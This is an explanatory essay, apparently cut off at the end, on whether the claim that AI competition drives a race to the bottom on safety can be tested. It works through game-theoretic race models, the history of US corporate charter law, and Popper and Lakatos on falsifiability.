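# Can the claim that AI competition causes a race to the bottom on safety be tested?

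## What is a race to the bottom on AI safety?

In a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers a standard because its rivals have lowered theirs, or because it expects them to, and all of them end up below the level they would have chosen together. Lawyers and economists first used the idea for governments that compete for business by relaxing their company law, taxes or labour rules. Writers on AI apply it to the companies and states that build the most capable systems. They argue that a developer that spends an extra six months testing a system may lose the market to one that does not, so every developer tests less than it would like to. David Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* (The Straits Times, September 2026) describes AI as an arms race in which no one wants to be the first to ease up.

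The standard at stake is safety effort, meaning the time, money and staff a developer spends, and the deployment it forgoes, to reduce the harm its systems may do. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, describes responsible development as including testing a system while it is being built, delaying its release until the evidence is good enough, and dropping projects that fail a high bar of safety. Most of these measures take time, which a racing company lacks.

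### Two companies and one prize

In a simple game, two companies can both cut safety even though both would prefer that neither did. North and South are developing the same kind of system, and each chooses to be careful or to hurry. Whoever finishes first wins a prize worth 100, and the other gets nothing. A system built carefully works, but one built in a hurry fails 30 per cent of the time, and a failure destroys the prize. If both companies go at the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first, but a company that hurries alone finishes first 80 per cent of the time.

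These numbers determine each company's expected earnings. If both companies are careful, each expects 50. If both hurry, each expects half of 70, or 35. If only one hurries, it expects 80 per cent of 70, or 56, and its careful rival expects 20. The table lists North's payoff first.

| | South is careful | South hurries |
|---|---|---|
| North is careful | 50, 50 | 20, 56 |
| North hurries | 56, 20 | 35, 35 |

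If South is careful, North earns 50 by being careful and 56 by hurrying. If South hurries, North earns 20 by being careful and 35 by hurrying. North therefore hurries whatever it expects South to do, and South does the same because it faces the same payoffs. Each earns 35, when both could have earned 50 by being careful. Neither can fix this alone, because a company that goes back to being careful while the other hurries drops from 35 to 20. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is one kind of coordination failure, an outcome that every party likes less than another available one but that persists because no party gains by changing course alone.

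When both companies hurry, each still has an even chance of winning, as it did when both were careful. The only lasting change is that the winning system is more dangerous.

Changing one payoff can remove the trap for companies that trust each other. Suppose both companies have publicly promised to be careful. A company that breaks the promise alone loses customers worth 16, so its payoff falls from 56 to 40, but if both break it, neither stands out and their payoffs don't change. A company that expects its rival to be careful now does best by being careful too (50 against 40), though hurrying is still the best answer to a rival that hurries (35 against 20). If North thinks South will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 50*p* + 20(1 − *p*) to North and hurrying is worth 40*p* + 35(1 − *p*), so North does better by being careful when *p* is above 0.6. In the original game,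 hurrying was better whatever the value of *p*. A fine of 16 on every company that hurries, whatever its rival does, would make trust unnecessary, because hurrying would then earn 40 against a careful rival and 19 against one that hurries, compared with 50 and 20 for being careful.

Askell and colleagues give the test in general form. Let *a* be a company's payoff when both companies are careful, *b* when it alone is careful, *c* when it alone hurries and *d* when both hurry, and let *p* be the probability that the other company is careful. Care is rational if *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. The companies have a collective action problem when care is irrational for both but each prefers *a* to *d*. Raising *a* or *b*, or lowering *c* or *d*, favours care, and in most such games so does more trust. Askell and colleagues use this to explain why drug companies do not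 race to the bottom on product safety, even though they gain a great deal from reaching the market early. Regulators, courts and customers have already lowered the payoffs from carelessness in that industry.

The second half of their test matters because if the companies are content with low safety and only the public suffers, regulators have a problem but the companies aren't in a trap. Some traps for companies also benefit everyone else. For example, a price war leaves every seller worse off than an agreement to keep prices high would, but customers gain from it.

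The table simplifies a good deal, as Askell and colleagues admit of their own version. Real companies can choose among many levels of caution, and they may not be able to tell whether a rival is keeping its word. They also interact repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier because a company can respond later if a rival breaks a promise. Modeling only a single round therefore probably makes the prospects for cooperation look worse than they are.

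### Competitive pressure as a slope

The result in this example depends largely on the assumption that a company that hurries alone finishes first 80 per cent of the time. Suppose the figure is 60 per cent instead, while the prize, the number of rivals and the risk of failure stay the same. A company that hurries against a careful rival then expects 42, less than the 50 it would get by being careful. A company that stays careful against a hurried rival expects 40, more than the 35 it would get by hurrying too. Care is now the better choice in both cases, because hurrying does less to improve a company's chance of finishing first.

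The political scientist Allan Dafoe defines competitive pressure as how much a developer's chance of winning rises with each additional unit it invests in winning, with its rivals' investment held fixed. If the contest is decided by chance, extra investment doesn't improve the odds, so a developer has no reason to give up anything for speed. If two developers are closely matched and effort reliably improves performance, competitive pressure can be high.

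Hurrying also adds little to the chance of winning for a developer that is far ahead, because that chance is already close to its maximum. If the leader wins 98 per cent of the time when it is careful and 99 per cent when it hurries, then with the failure rate used above, hurrying would cut its expected payoff from 98 to 69.3. A developer that is far behind may be in the same position. If hurrying lifts its chance from 2 per cent to 2.5, its expected payoff falls from 2 to 1.75. The number of competitors is therefore a poor guide to competitive pressure, since two evenly matched developers can put more pressure on each other than ten companies with one far ahead.

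Dafoe distinguishes safety that helps a developer compete from safety that does not improve performance. Competition rewards the first kind, since customers avoid a product that keeps breaking, so the argument concerns only the second. The argument applies even when failures don't hurt outsiders. In the example, a failure harms only the company that caused it, and both companies still take the risk. When failures also hurt outsiders, a developer ignores part of the damage and has a stronger incentive to rush.

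All this assumes that coming first is worth more than coming second, which Askell and colleagues acknowledge is uncertain. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and wait to see what regulators do, and some business researchers think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. A race to the bottom is less likely when coming first is worth little. Askell and colleagues present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios.

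### From company charters to AI

The idea of a race to the bottom is older than the phrase. Many accounts credit the phrase to US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *Liggett v. Lee* (1933), a case about a Florida tax on chain stores. The wording in the copy published by Justia, a legal publisher, is slightly different: "The race was one not of diligence, but of laxity."

Brandeis was describing American company law. In the nineteenth century the states limited how big a company could grow and what it could do. New York capped the capital of most business corporations at 2 million dollars until 1881 and at 5 million until 1890. Then smaller states discovered that they could earn fees by selling charters without such limits to companies that did their business elsewhere. New Jersey was especially successful at this. In 1892 the governor of New York approved a special charter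 for General Electric on the ground that the company would otherwise go to New Jersey for one. Brandeis argued that the leading industrial states dropped their limits because they had come to think them futile, not because they thought them wrong. The central idea of a race to the bottom is that competition can lead competitors to act against their own preferences, as it does in the payoff table.

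Brandeis's footnotes show that states could lose business by being either stricter than their rivals or too lax. New Jersey tried to tighten its rules again in 1913 by forbidding companies to hold one another's stock, but it repealed the ban in 1917 after a commission reported that companies and their fees were leaving for other states. Arizona and South Dakota made their charters so cheap and loose that they attracted dubious companies, investors grew wary, and respectable businesses stayed away. Loosening the rules stopped being profitable for these states well before the rules were as loose as they could be.

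The law professor William Cary revived the argument in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1974, blaming Delaware and calling for national standards. Others replied that the states were competing to write better law. Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, thought the dispute was misconceived because the main pressure on Delaware comes from the federal government, not other states. Specialists could not agree on the direction of the race or on who was in it, even though the statutes are public and the competitors are known.

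The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, applied the idea far beyond law. He uses Moloch, a god from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, as a name for the forces that push competitors into results nobody wants. His essay popularised the term multipolar trap, which means a coordination failure among several competitors in which those who give up a shared value outcompete those who keep it. In the passage that the Alignment Forum quotes, competitors get a chance to sacrifice some value for an advantage. Those who take it prosper, and the others die out. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but everyone is worse off. The forum adds its own example of scientists who spend more and more hours on grant applications but, as a group, receive no more money than before.

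Alexander's version adds selection, so the competitors in a multipolar trap, unlike North and South, don't have to calculate. A developer whose leaders would never cut safety may lose its investors and staff to one whose leaders would, and the industry's average safety standard then falls even though no company has lowered its own. Alexander also lists things that restrain such traps, including spare resources, physical limits and coordination. A common objection to the essay is that it treats competition as nearly perfect, whereas most real competitors have enough slack to keep some unprofitable values.

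Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman applied the argument to AI with a mathematical model of teams racing to build a powerful system. According to Askell and colleagues, the three concluded that a frontrunner takes more risks when it has a close competitor, and they also considered enmity, or how much each team would hate to see the other win. Askell and colleagues then turned to companies that face customers, courts and regulators, and argued that competition can make them invest less in responsible development "than they otherwise would". They said it was an open question whether an AI race will become a collective action problem, and how bad a one.

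### Three claims under one name

People who say there is a race to the bottom on AI safety may mean that such a race is possible, that more competition makes developers less safe than they would have been with less of it, or that safety standards are falling over time towards some floor. All three seem to be true in the story of the company charters, which is perhaps why the same phrase is used for them all. In AI, some can easily be true while others are false.

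The payoff table contains no contradiction, which is enough to show that a race to the bottom is possible. Nothing OpenAI or Google does could refute the table, but for the same reason it gives no information about whether their payoffs resemble North's and South's.

The claim about the effect of competition compares what a developer does with what it would have done under a different degree of competition, while the claim about falling standards compares a developer with its own past. The invented figures below show how much the two comparisons can differ. They give the percentage of staff time that three developers spend on safety in three successive years with close rivals, and the percentage they would have spent without them.

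| Developer | With close rivals | Without close rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4, 6, 8 | 6, 10, 14 |
| Birch | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Cedar | 10, 8, 6 | 10, 8, 6 |

Alder's safety effort doubles in two years because its systems are becoming more dangerous and its customers more demanding. Yet competition keeps that effort two percentage points lower than it would otherwise be in the first year and six points lower in the third, so the harm from competition grows even as safety effort rises. If Alder's rivals are in the same position, and all of them, including Alder, would have preferred the higher levels they would have reached without competition, this is a race to the bottom in the sense that matters, and the rise in safety effort does not refute it.

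Cedar is the opposite case. Its safety effort falls every year for reasons unrelated to its rivals, perhaps because automated tests have taken over work that people used to do.

Birch has the worst record of the three in every year, but competition is not the reason. Askell and colleagues list several causes of weak safety that can exist even when a company has no rivals. Customers may be unable to judge how safe a system is. Managers may be overconfident about its safety, or the company may be badly governed. Much of the harm may fall on third parties who cannot make the developer pay for it.

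Public argument about AI often slides from Birch to Alder. Kim describes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. If Coxon is right, safety at two leading developers is too low. He also described them as "racing", and he was well placed to see how they behave. But he saw two companies under competition, which is the middle column of the table, and nobody observes the right-hand column.

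Developers would not necessarily invest more in safety if they faced no competition. Askell and colleagues argue that a company certain of being first would still invest in safety only as far as customers, courts and regulators reward it. If the company could also keep later competitors out of the market, customers would probably reward safety less, since they would have nowhere else to go. Competition might therefore lead developers to raise their safety standards instead, which is known as a race to the top.

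## What do the formal models of AI races predict?

North and South could choose only between care and hurry, and their payoffs were numbers picked for the example. In models built by economists and political scientists, developers can choose any level of safety, and their payoffs depend on conditions such as the number of rivals, the size of the lead and what each side knows about the other. These models yield comparative statics, which are predictions of how an outcome changes when one condition changes and the others stay fixed. Testing whether competition lowers safety requires predictions of this kind, because knowing only that developers are in a race isn't enough to predict which of them will be less careful, or when.

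### A race that the highest score wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its system first. A weaker team can therefore win by neglecting safety. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's safety matters, because the other teams never switch their systems on.

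A team receives 1 if it wins and its system works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins and the rival's system works, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team may have low enmity because coming first is not worth much more than coming second, rather than because it is friendly towards its rivals, as Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*.

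Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of its closest rival by a gap *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *D*. A rival that does this by a hair wins and expects a payoff of about *s* − *D*. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader's system works with probability *s* and is then worth 1 − *e* to the rival. Overtaking doesn't pay if

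*s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader chooses the most safety it can have without losing its lead, which is *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1.

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The rival would have to go below 0.2 to overtake, which would give it a payoff of at most 0.2. It gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by staying behind, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.6, the rival could overtake with a safety level just under 0.4 and get a payoff of just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 for staying behind.

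So the leader wins, but its system causes a disaster 60 per cent of the time. If both teams took full precautions, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would be 1 for the leader and 0.5 for its rival, instead of 0.4 and 0.2. But the rival could then drop its safety to just under 0.8, overtake the leader and expect almost 0.8 rather than 0.5. The leader would have to cut its own safety in response. These successive cuts would be a race to the bottom in the strict sense, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest they could continue in small steps until the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team gains by changing alone.

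The number of teams matters only because it affects the gap between the top two. Suppose that capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and that enmity is 1, so the leader's safety equals its lead. On average, *n* random points divide a line of length 1 into *n* + 1 stretches of length 1/(*n* + 1), and one of those stretches is the leader's lead. Expected safety is therefore 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. In this version of the model, adding a sixth team far behind the others changes nothing, but adding one almost as capable as the leader removes nearly all of the leader's safety.

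If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, expected safety rises from 0.33 to 0.58 with two teams and from 0.17 to 0.33 with five. Bova and colleagues use this effect to study a proposal called the Windfall Clause, in which companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner gives away half of its prize, and all the companies regard the donations as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, the clause multiplies effective enmity by 0.625. Enmity of 0.8 becomes 0.5, and a leader with a gap of 0.2 raises its safety from 0.25 to 0.4. Bova and colleagues find that companies would often be better off signing the clause, and that they gain most from it when the race is most dangerous. The predicted effect is also interesting because the clause changes what the companies stand to win without changing who they are or how many compete.

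### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know less. In one case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They argue that this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

The teams are equally ignorant, so they all choose the same safety *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Capabilities fall at random between 0 and *µ*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*, so the team gains *εes*/*µ*. It also loses *ε*/*n*, because the risk of disaster rises by *ε* in the cases where it wins. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and if that is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With *µ* and *e* both equal to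 1, safety is 1/2 with two teams and 1/5 with five.

In the remaining case, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams are more careful than weak ones because they expect to win anyway.

The formulas give these values for the winner's expected safety:

| Highest capability *µ* and enmity *e* | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
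|---|---|---|---|---|
| *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| | 5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| *µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| | 5 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| *µ* = 5, *e* = 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| | 5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

Armstrong and colleagues stress that information is dangerous, and complete ignorance is at least as safe as private or public knowledge in every row. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in the middle rows, but less safe in the bottom rows, where capabilities vary widely. When knowledge is private, only weak teams take big risks, so the winner takes big risks only if every team is weak. When knowledge is public, a strong leader also takes risks if the second team is close, which happens much more often.

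Adding rivals can also either raise or lower safety. When knowledge is private and capabilities vary widely, going from two teams to five raises expected safety slightly, from 0.97 to 0.99, because the most capable of five teams is very unlikely to be a weak one. In this model, then, more competitors mean less safety only under certain assumptions about what the competitors know.

### When the stronger team can lose

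In the model of Armstrong and colleagues the tiniest advantage in score guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with a contest that involves luck. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, which could be an AI system or a biological weapon. Each state's performance *k* is its capability minus its safety, as before, but state 1 now wins with probability

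exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably better performance leads to victory. A lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 73 per cent when it is 10 and over 99 per cent when it is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' race is the limiting case in which *m* is infinite.

Decisiveness is closely related to competitive pressure, the slope described earlier. If *P* is a state's chance of winning, a small gain in performance raises that chance at the rate *mP*(1 − *P*). The rate is highest, at *m*/4, when the two states perform equally well.

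When two states are equally capable, one that cuts its safety *s* by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *mε*/4, which raises its expected payoff by *es* times that amount. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2, since it wins half the time. The two effects balance at *s* = 2/(*me*), which is the level of safety both states choose. With enmity of 0.9, safety is 0.22 when *m* is 10 and 0.44 when *m* is 5, and the states take full precautions once *m* falls to about 2.2. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two equally capable teams with any enmity would take no precautions. That result is so extreme largely because the model assumes that even the smallest lead decides the race.

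A lead still makes the race safer on average, even though the laggard becomes less safe. When *m* is 10 and enmity is 1, two evenly matched states each choose a safety level of 0.2. If one of them is ahead by about 0.38 in capability, it raises its safety to 0.4 and the other lowers its safety to 0.13. The laggard wins a quarter of the time, so the winner's expected safety is 0.33. A researcher who looked only at the laggard would see safety fall as the gap widened, and might wrongly conclude that the race as a whole was becoming less safe.

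Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that decisiveness also determines whether public knowledge of states' capabilities increases the danger. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. In the case they plot (*µ* = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9), public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness (*m*) is above 6. Below that, the safety gained when states find they are far apart outweighs the safety lost when they find they are close.

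They also let the loser do damage. If the loser tests its own system during the race, part of the overall risk depends on a state that is probably weaker and less careful. Each state also benefits less from its own caution, so both invest less in it. Safety then falls for a reason absent from Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the loser's recklessness never hurts anyone.

The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues offer are illustrations, and one fits rather badly. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds by 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues say the United States took risks because it wrongly believed it was behind. By 1961 it knew that the Soviet Union had only 4 such missiles to its own 40. Yet the United States had over 1,000 by 1965, so the mistake can't explain most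 of the build-up. Missile numbers also measure how much a state armed, and show little about how carefully it developed the missiles.

The development of the atomic bomb is a closer match. Early estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. As the uncertainty shrank, American scientists began to conceal their work and the government spent heavily on the project. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as decisiveness rising and caution then falling. But the United States also entered the war during these years, which presumably raised enmity, so the effect of decisiveness can't be separated from the effect of enmity in this case. They admit that decisiveness is hard to quantify, and infer it from how confident people sounded about progress.

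### Laggards that gamble and companies that copy

Both models treat a race as a single round of choices. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race that runs over time. States gradually learn how to reduce a technology's risks, and each must decide whether to deploy it before learning enough. In this model, a lead can make the race more dangerous.

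An example with invented numbers shows how. A state that is behind can wait, and then the leader wins safely and the laggard receives 1 − *e*. Or it can deploy a crude version now, with a 30 per cent chance of winning, a 20 per cent chance of disaster and a 50 per cent chance that nothing happens and the leader wins. Deploying now has an expected payoff of 0.3 + 0.5(1 − *e*), which is more than 1 − *e* when enmity is above 0.4. If the laggard is so far behind that its crude version has only a 5 per cent chance of winning, and still a 20 per cent chance of disaster, it deploys only when enmity is above 0.8.

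Stafford and his co-authors find that when the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds off unless it catches up. When the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners. Catching up then lowers the shared risk, because the laggard no longer needs to rely on a technology it barely understands. The model by Armstrong and colleagues cannot produce this result because a leader that chooses its safety level correctly always wins, so a desperate laggard never gets to use its risky technology.

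*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that making a technology safer can make the race riskier. Suppose two states are using a modest version of a weapon that carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster, and are avoiding a more powerful version because its risk is 20 per cent. Researchers then reduce the 20 per cent to 12. If that is low enough for the states to switch, their risk rises from 5 per cent to 12. Stafford and his co-authors call this risk compensation. It arises when states are not yet deploying the riskiest versions, and it may cancel only part of the improvement. If the states in this example had already been using the powerful version, the same research would have made them safer.

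The Anh Han and colleagues drop the assumption that developers calculate their best response. They use evolutionary game theory, in which companies copy whichever strategies earn the most, so a strategy can spread even if no company calculated that it would succeed. Bova and colleagues summarise this work as predicting that companies will often ignore safety norms in the hope of beating their rivals, unless some policy gives them a reason not to.

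The predictions depend heavily on how long the race lasts. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts find that companies that ignore safety tend to win when the final prize can be reached soon. For example, a prize of 1,000 that is two years away is worth 500 for each year of work, far more than ordinary sales of 20 a year. If the prize is a century away, it is worth only 10 a year, and winning the race hardly affects which strategy earns most. Even in a short race, each company's interests conflict with society's only at some levels of risk. In a long race, under some conditions, companies are more cautious than is good for society. Behavioural researchers have since fitted a model of this kind to laboratory data.

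### Releasing early, or letting a rival go first

In all of these models, a race either gives each side a reason to hurry or gives it no reason to change what it does. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can also make companies wait too long by their own standards, because each would like the other to find out whether the technology is safe.

Two companies have each built an AI system and can release it in the first period or the second. A safe system earns a profit in every period it is on sale. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe, and the company pays for part of the harm. Releasing a system shows whether it is safe, and the company can withdraw an unsafe one after one period. A company that waits tests its system privately in the first period. These tests never flag a safe system as unsafe, but they may fail to detect an unsafe one. A company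 that enters first with a safe system keeps more than half the market when its rival enters. The two systems may also be similar, so if one is unsafe, the other probably is too.

Suppose a company with the whole market earns 100 per period from a safe system, an unsafe system costs 1,000 in liability, and the first company to enter keeps 70 per cent of the market. The two companies' systems are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe. The table shows a company's expected profit over the two periods in two cases. In the first, the systems have a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, and tests always detect an unsafe system. In the second, the chance is 15 per cent, and tests detect an unsafe system 70 per cent of the time.

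| | 10% chance unsafe, perfect tests | 15% chance unsafe, 70% tests |
|---|---|---|
| Both release early | 40 | 10 |
| Both wait | 45 | 4.25 |
| It releases early, its rival waits | 53 | −5.5 |
| It waits, its rival releases early | 27 | 25.5 |

In the left-hand column, releasing early loses 10 in the first period, since it earns 90 on average and costs 100. But a company that releases early while its rival waits can expect 63 in the second period (90 per cent of 70), for a total of 53. Releasing early is better whether the rival also releases early (40 against 27) or waits (53 against 45). Both companies therefore release early and earn 40 each, although they could have earned 45 each if both had waited. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that North and South faced.

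The right-hand column is also a prisoner's dilemma, but in the opposite direction. If the rival releases early, a company that waits learns for free whether its own system is safe, and it expects to earn 25.5, compared with 10 if it also releases early. If the rival waits, a company that releases early loses money. So both wait, each hoping to free-ride on the other's experiment, and they earn 4.25 each, although they would earn 10 each if both released early. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

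"Insufficient" here means too little for the companies' joint profits, and the public may still benefit. Choi and colleagues find that when a catastrophe would do very great harm to society, it is generally best that neither company releases in the first period, so free-riding can produce the outcome a regulator would want. This result is still awkward for the theory of a race to the bottom, because the same kind of rivalry produces delay instead of haste in this model.

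Free-riding depends on the assumption that a bad release does limited damage and that everyone can learn from it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster leaves every team with nothing, so a rival that waited could not use what it learned. Which assumption fits AI better probably depends on the danger. A company can watch a rival's chatbot give harmful advice and fix its own before release. But waiting for a rival to go first would not protect a company from a system that nobody can switch off.

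A smaller advantage for the first mover can remove the left-hand dilemma. If the first company to enter keeps 60 per cent of the market instead of 70, going first alone yields 44, less than the 45 from waiting together. Waiting alone yields 36, less than the 40 from releasing early together. Each company therefore wants to do what the other does. Waiting together and releasing early together are both stable, and the result depends on what each company expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues attribute the bad outcome, in which both release early, to the fear of missing out. At 55 per cent, waiting is the better choice whatever the rival does.

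When tests are perfect, companies have more reason to release early if their systems are similar. If the systems are unrelated, there is a fair chance that only one is safe, and its owner then has the whole market whether or not it released first. If they are similar, both companies will probably be selling in the second period, so the first mover's larger share matters more. For example, when the first mover keeps 62 per cent of the market, early release and waiting are both equilibria if the systems are unrelated, but early release is the only equilibrium if they are identical. When tests are weak, similarity also makes a rival's release more informative, which encourages waiting.

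Across the full range of their model, Choi and colleagues find that better tests can make a race to the bottom more or less likely. The left-hand column assumes perfect tests and a 10 per cent chance that the systems are unsafe. If tests detect the danger only 70 per cent of the time, waiting together is worth 19.5 instead of 45, because some unsafe systems pass the tests, while releasing early together is still worth 40. Both companies release early, as they did with perfect tests, but this isn't a race to the bottom because they would have chosen the same thing together. An observer who saw both companies release early could not tell the two situations apart without knowing how good their private tests were.

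A company without rivals may still be careless, and Choi and colleagues calculate how much liability would correct this. A monopolist's interests match society's when its liability equals the total harm divided by 1 + *C*, where *C* is the benefit to consumers for each unit of profit. If consumers gain as much as the company does, the company should pay for half of the harm. With two companies, a similar rule can align their joint interest with the public's, but each may still have its own reason to act before the other.

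### Where the models disagree

The table shows what each model predicts for safety when one condition increases. A plus means more safety, a minus means less, and ± means that the direction depends on other conditions. A dot means that the model doesn't predict a direction. The model by Choi and colleagues has no continuous measure of safety, so its minus means that a race to the bottom becomes more likely.

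| Condition that increases | Armstrong and colleagues | Emery-Xu and colleagues | *Safety Not Guaranteed* | Choi and colleagues | Assumption that decides the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rivals | −, but ± if each team knows only its own capability | · | · | · | Whether a strong leader can see that a rival is close |
| Size of the lead | + | + when capabilities are public | ± | · | Whether a laggard can deploy before the leader has won |
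| Public knowledge of capabilities, compared with private | ± | ± | · | · | How hostile the rivals are, how widely capabilities vary and how far luck decides the race |
| Advantage of coming first (enmity in the models of teams and states) | − | − | − | − | None: the models agree |
| Decisiveness of the race | · (always total) | − in most cases | · | · | Whether a tiny advantage guarantees victory |
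| Similarity of technologies | · | · | · | −, but weak tests also encourage waiting | Whether a company can learn from a rival's failure |
| Precision of testing | · | · | · | ± | Whether the companies would have chosen together to wait |
| Safety of the technology itself | · | · | ± | · | Whether rivals already use the most dangerous version |

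## Does the theory say anything if it can explain every outcome?

Someone who can choose among these models after seeing what a company did can explain almost anything. If North cuts its testing from eight weeks to three, they can say it was racing because South was close behind. If North extends its testing to twelve weeks, they can say that its customers would have punished a broken promise, that its lead was large enough that it didn't need to hurry, or that it was waiting to learn from South's mistakes. If North keeps to eight weeks, they can say that the pressure to hurry and the fear of a scandal must have cancelled out. A believer in the race can always find an explanation like these, so nothing a company did would count against the belief.

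Each of these stories rests on a mechanism that economists have modelled, and each may well be true of some company. But the mechanism is chosen after the outcome is known, so the outcome can't test the theory. A theory used this way has no empirical content, meaning that it doesn't rule out any possible observation or even make one improbable. The theory of a race to the top can fail in the same way. Its defenders can attribute every new safeguard to competition for customers, and every cut to customers who don't yet understand what they are buying.

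### Falsifiability and the repair of theories

The philosopher Karl Popper made this complaint about psychology. Popper (1962) recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler easily explained the case without having seen the child. When Popper asked why he was so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that he supposed Adler would now add this case to it.

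In *Science as Falsification*, Popper compares a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it with a man who gives his life trying to save the child. In Freud's terms, the first man suffers from repression and the second has achieved sublimation. In Adler's terms, both men feel inferior and need to prove their daring, the first by committing a crime and the second by attempting a rescue. We can compare the two men to a company that drops its safety tests and a company that adds to them.

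Popper admired Einstein's theory of gravity because it could have failed. It implied that starlight passing close to the Sun bends about twice as much as it would under Newton's theory. During the eclipse of 29 May 1919, British teams in Brazil and on an island off West Africa photographed stars near the Sun, then compared the photographs with earlier ones of the same stars. As Simply Psychology's *Karl Popper* recounts, the measured shift was much closer to Einstein's value than to Newton's, and a different result would have refuted Einstein. Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that it rules out something people could conceivably observe.

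However, a theory can rarely be tested on its own. The physicist Pierre Duhem and later the philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that a prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as how the instruments work and what other forces are present. If the prediction fails, we can conclude only that the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated with Newton's laws. They kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to the predicted place. When Mercury strayed too, some astronomers supposed that another planet, Vulcan, orbited near the Sun. Nobody ever found it, and Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's orbit without it.

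The prediction that North will cut its tests also assumes that North knows South is close, that speed wins customers, and that North's managers care about winning. If North doesn't cut its tests, it may be only that one of these assumptions is false, and a defender of the theory can reasonably ask which one.

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who revised Popper's view, tried to separate good repairs from bad ones. He saw science as made up of research programmes, each with a hard core of principles that its supporters protect by adjusting the auxiliary assumptions around it, as the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lakatos, Imre* explains. His test, in *Science as Successful Prediction*, is that a new version must have "corroborated excess empirical content" over the old one, meaning that it makes new predictions and at least some of them turn out true. The prediction of Neptune passed this test, but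 the prediction of Vulcan failed because no such planet exists.

Suppose North adds tests and a defender of the race theory replies that North had money to spare. This reply is useful if it leads to a further prediction, such as that North will drop the tests when money runs short, or that poorer companies have already dropped theirs. But if the defender finds that rich and poor companies test equally, and then switches to an explanation based on reputation, and later to one based on trust between managers, the theory has become what Lakatos called a degenerating research programme.

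### Alexander's critics

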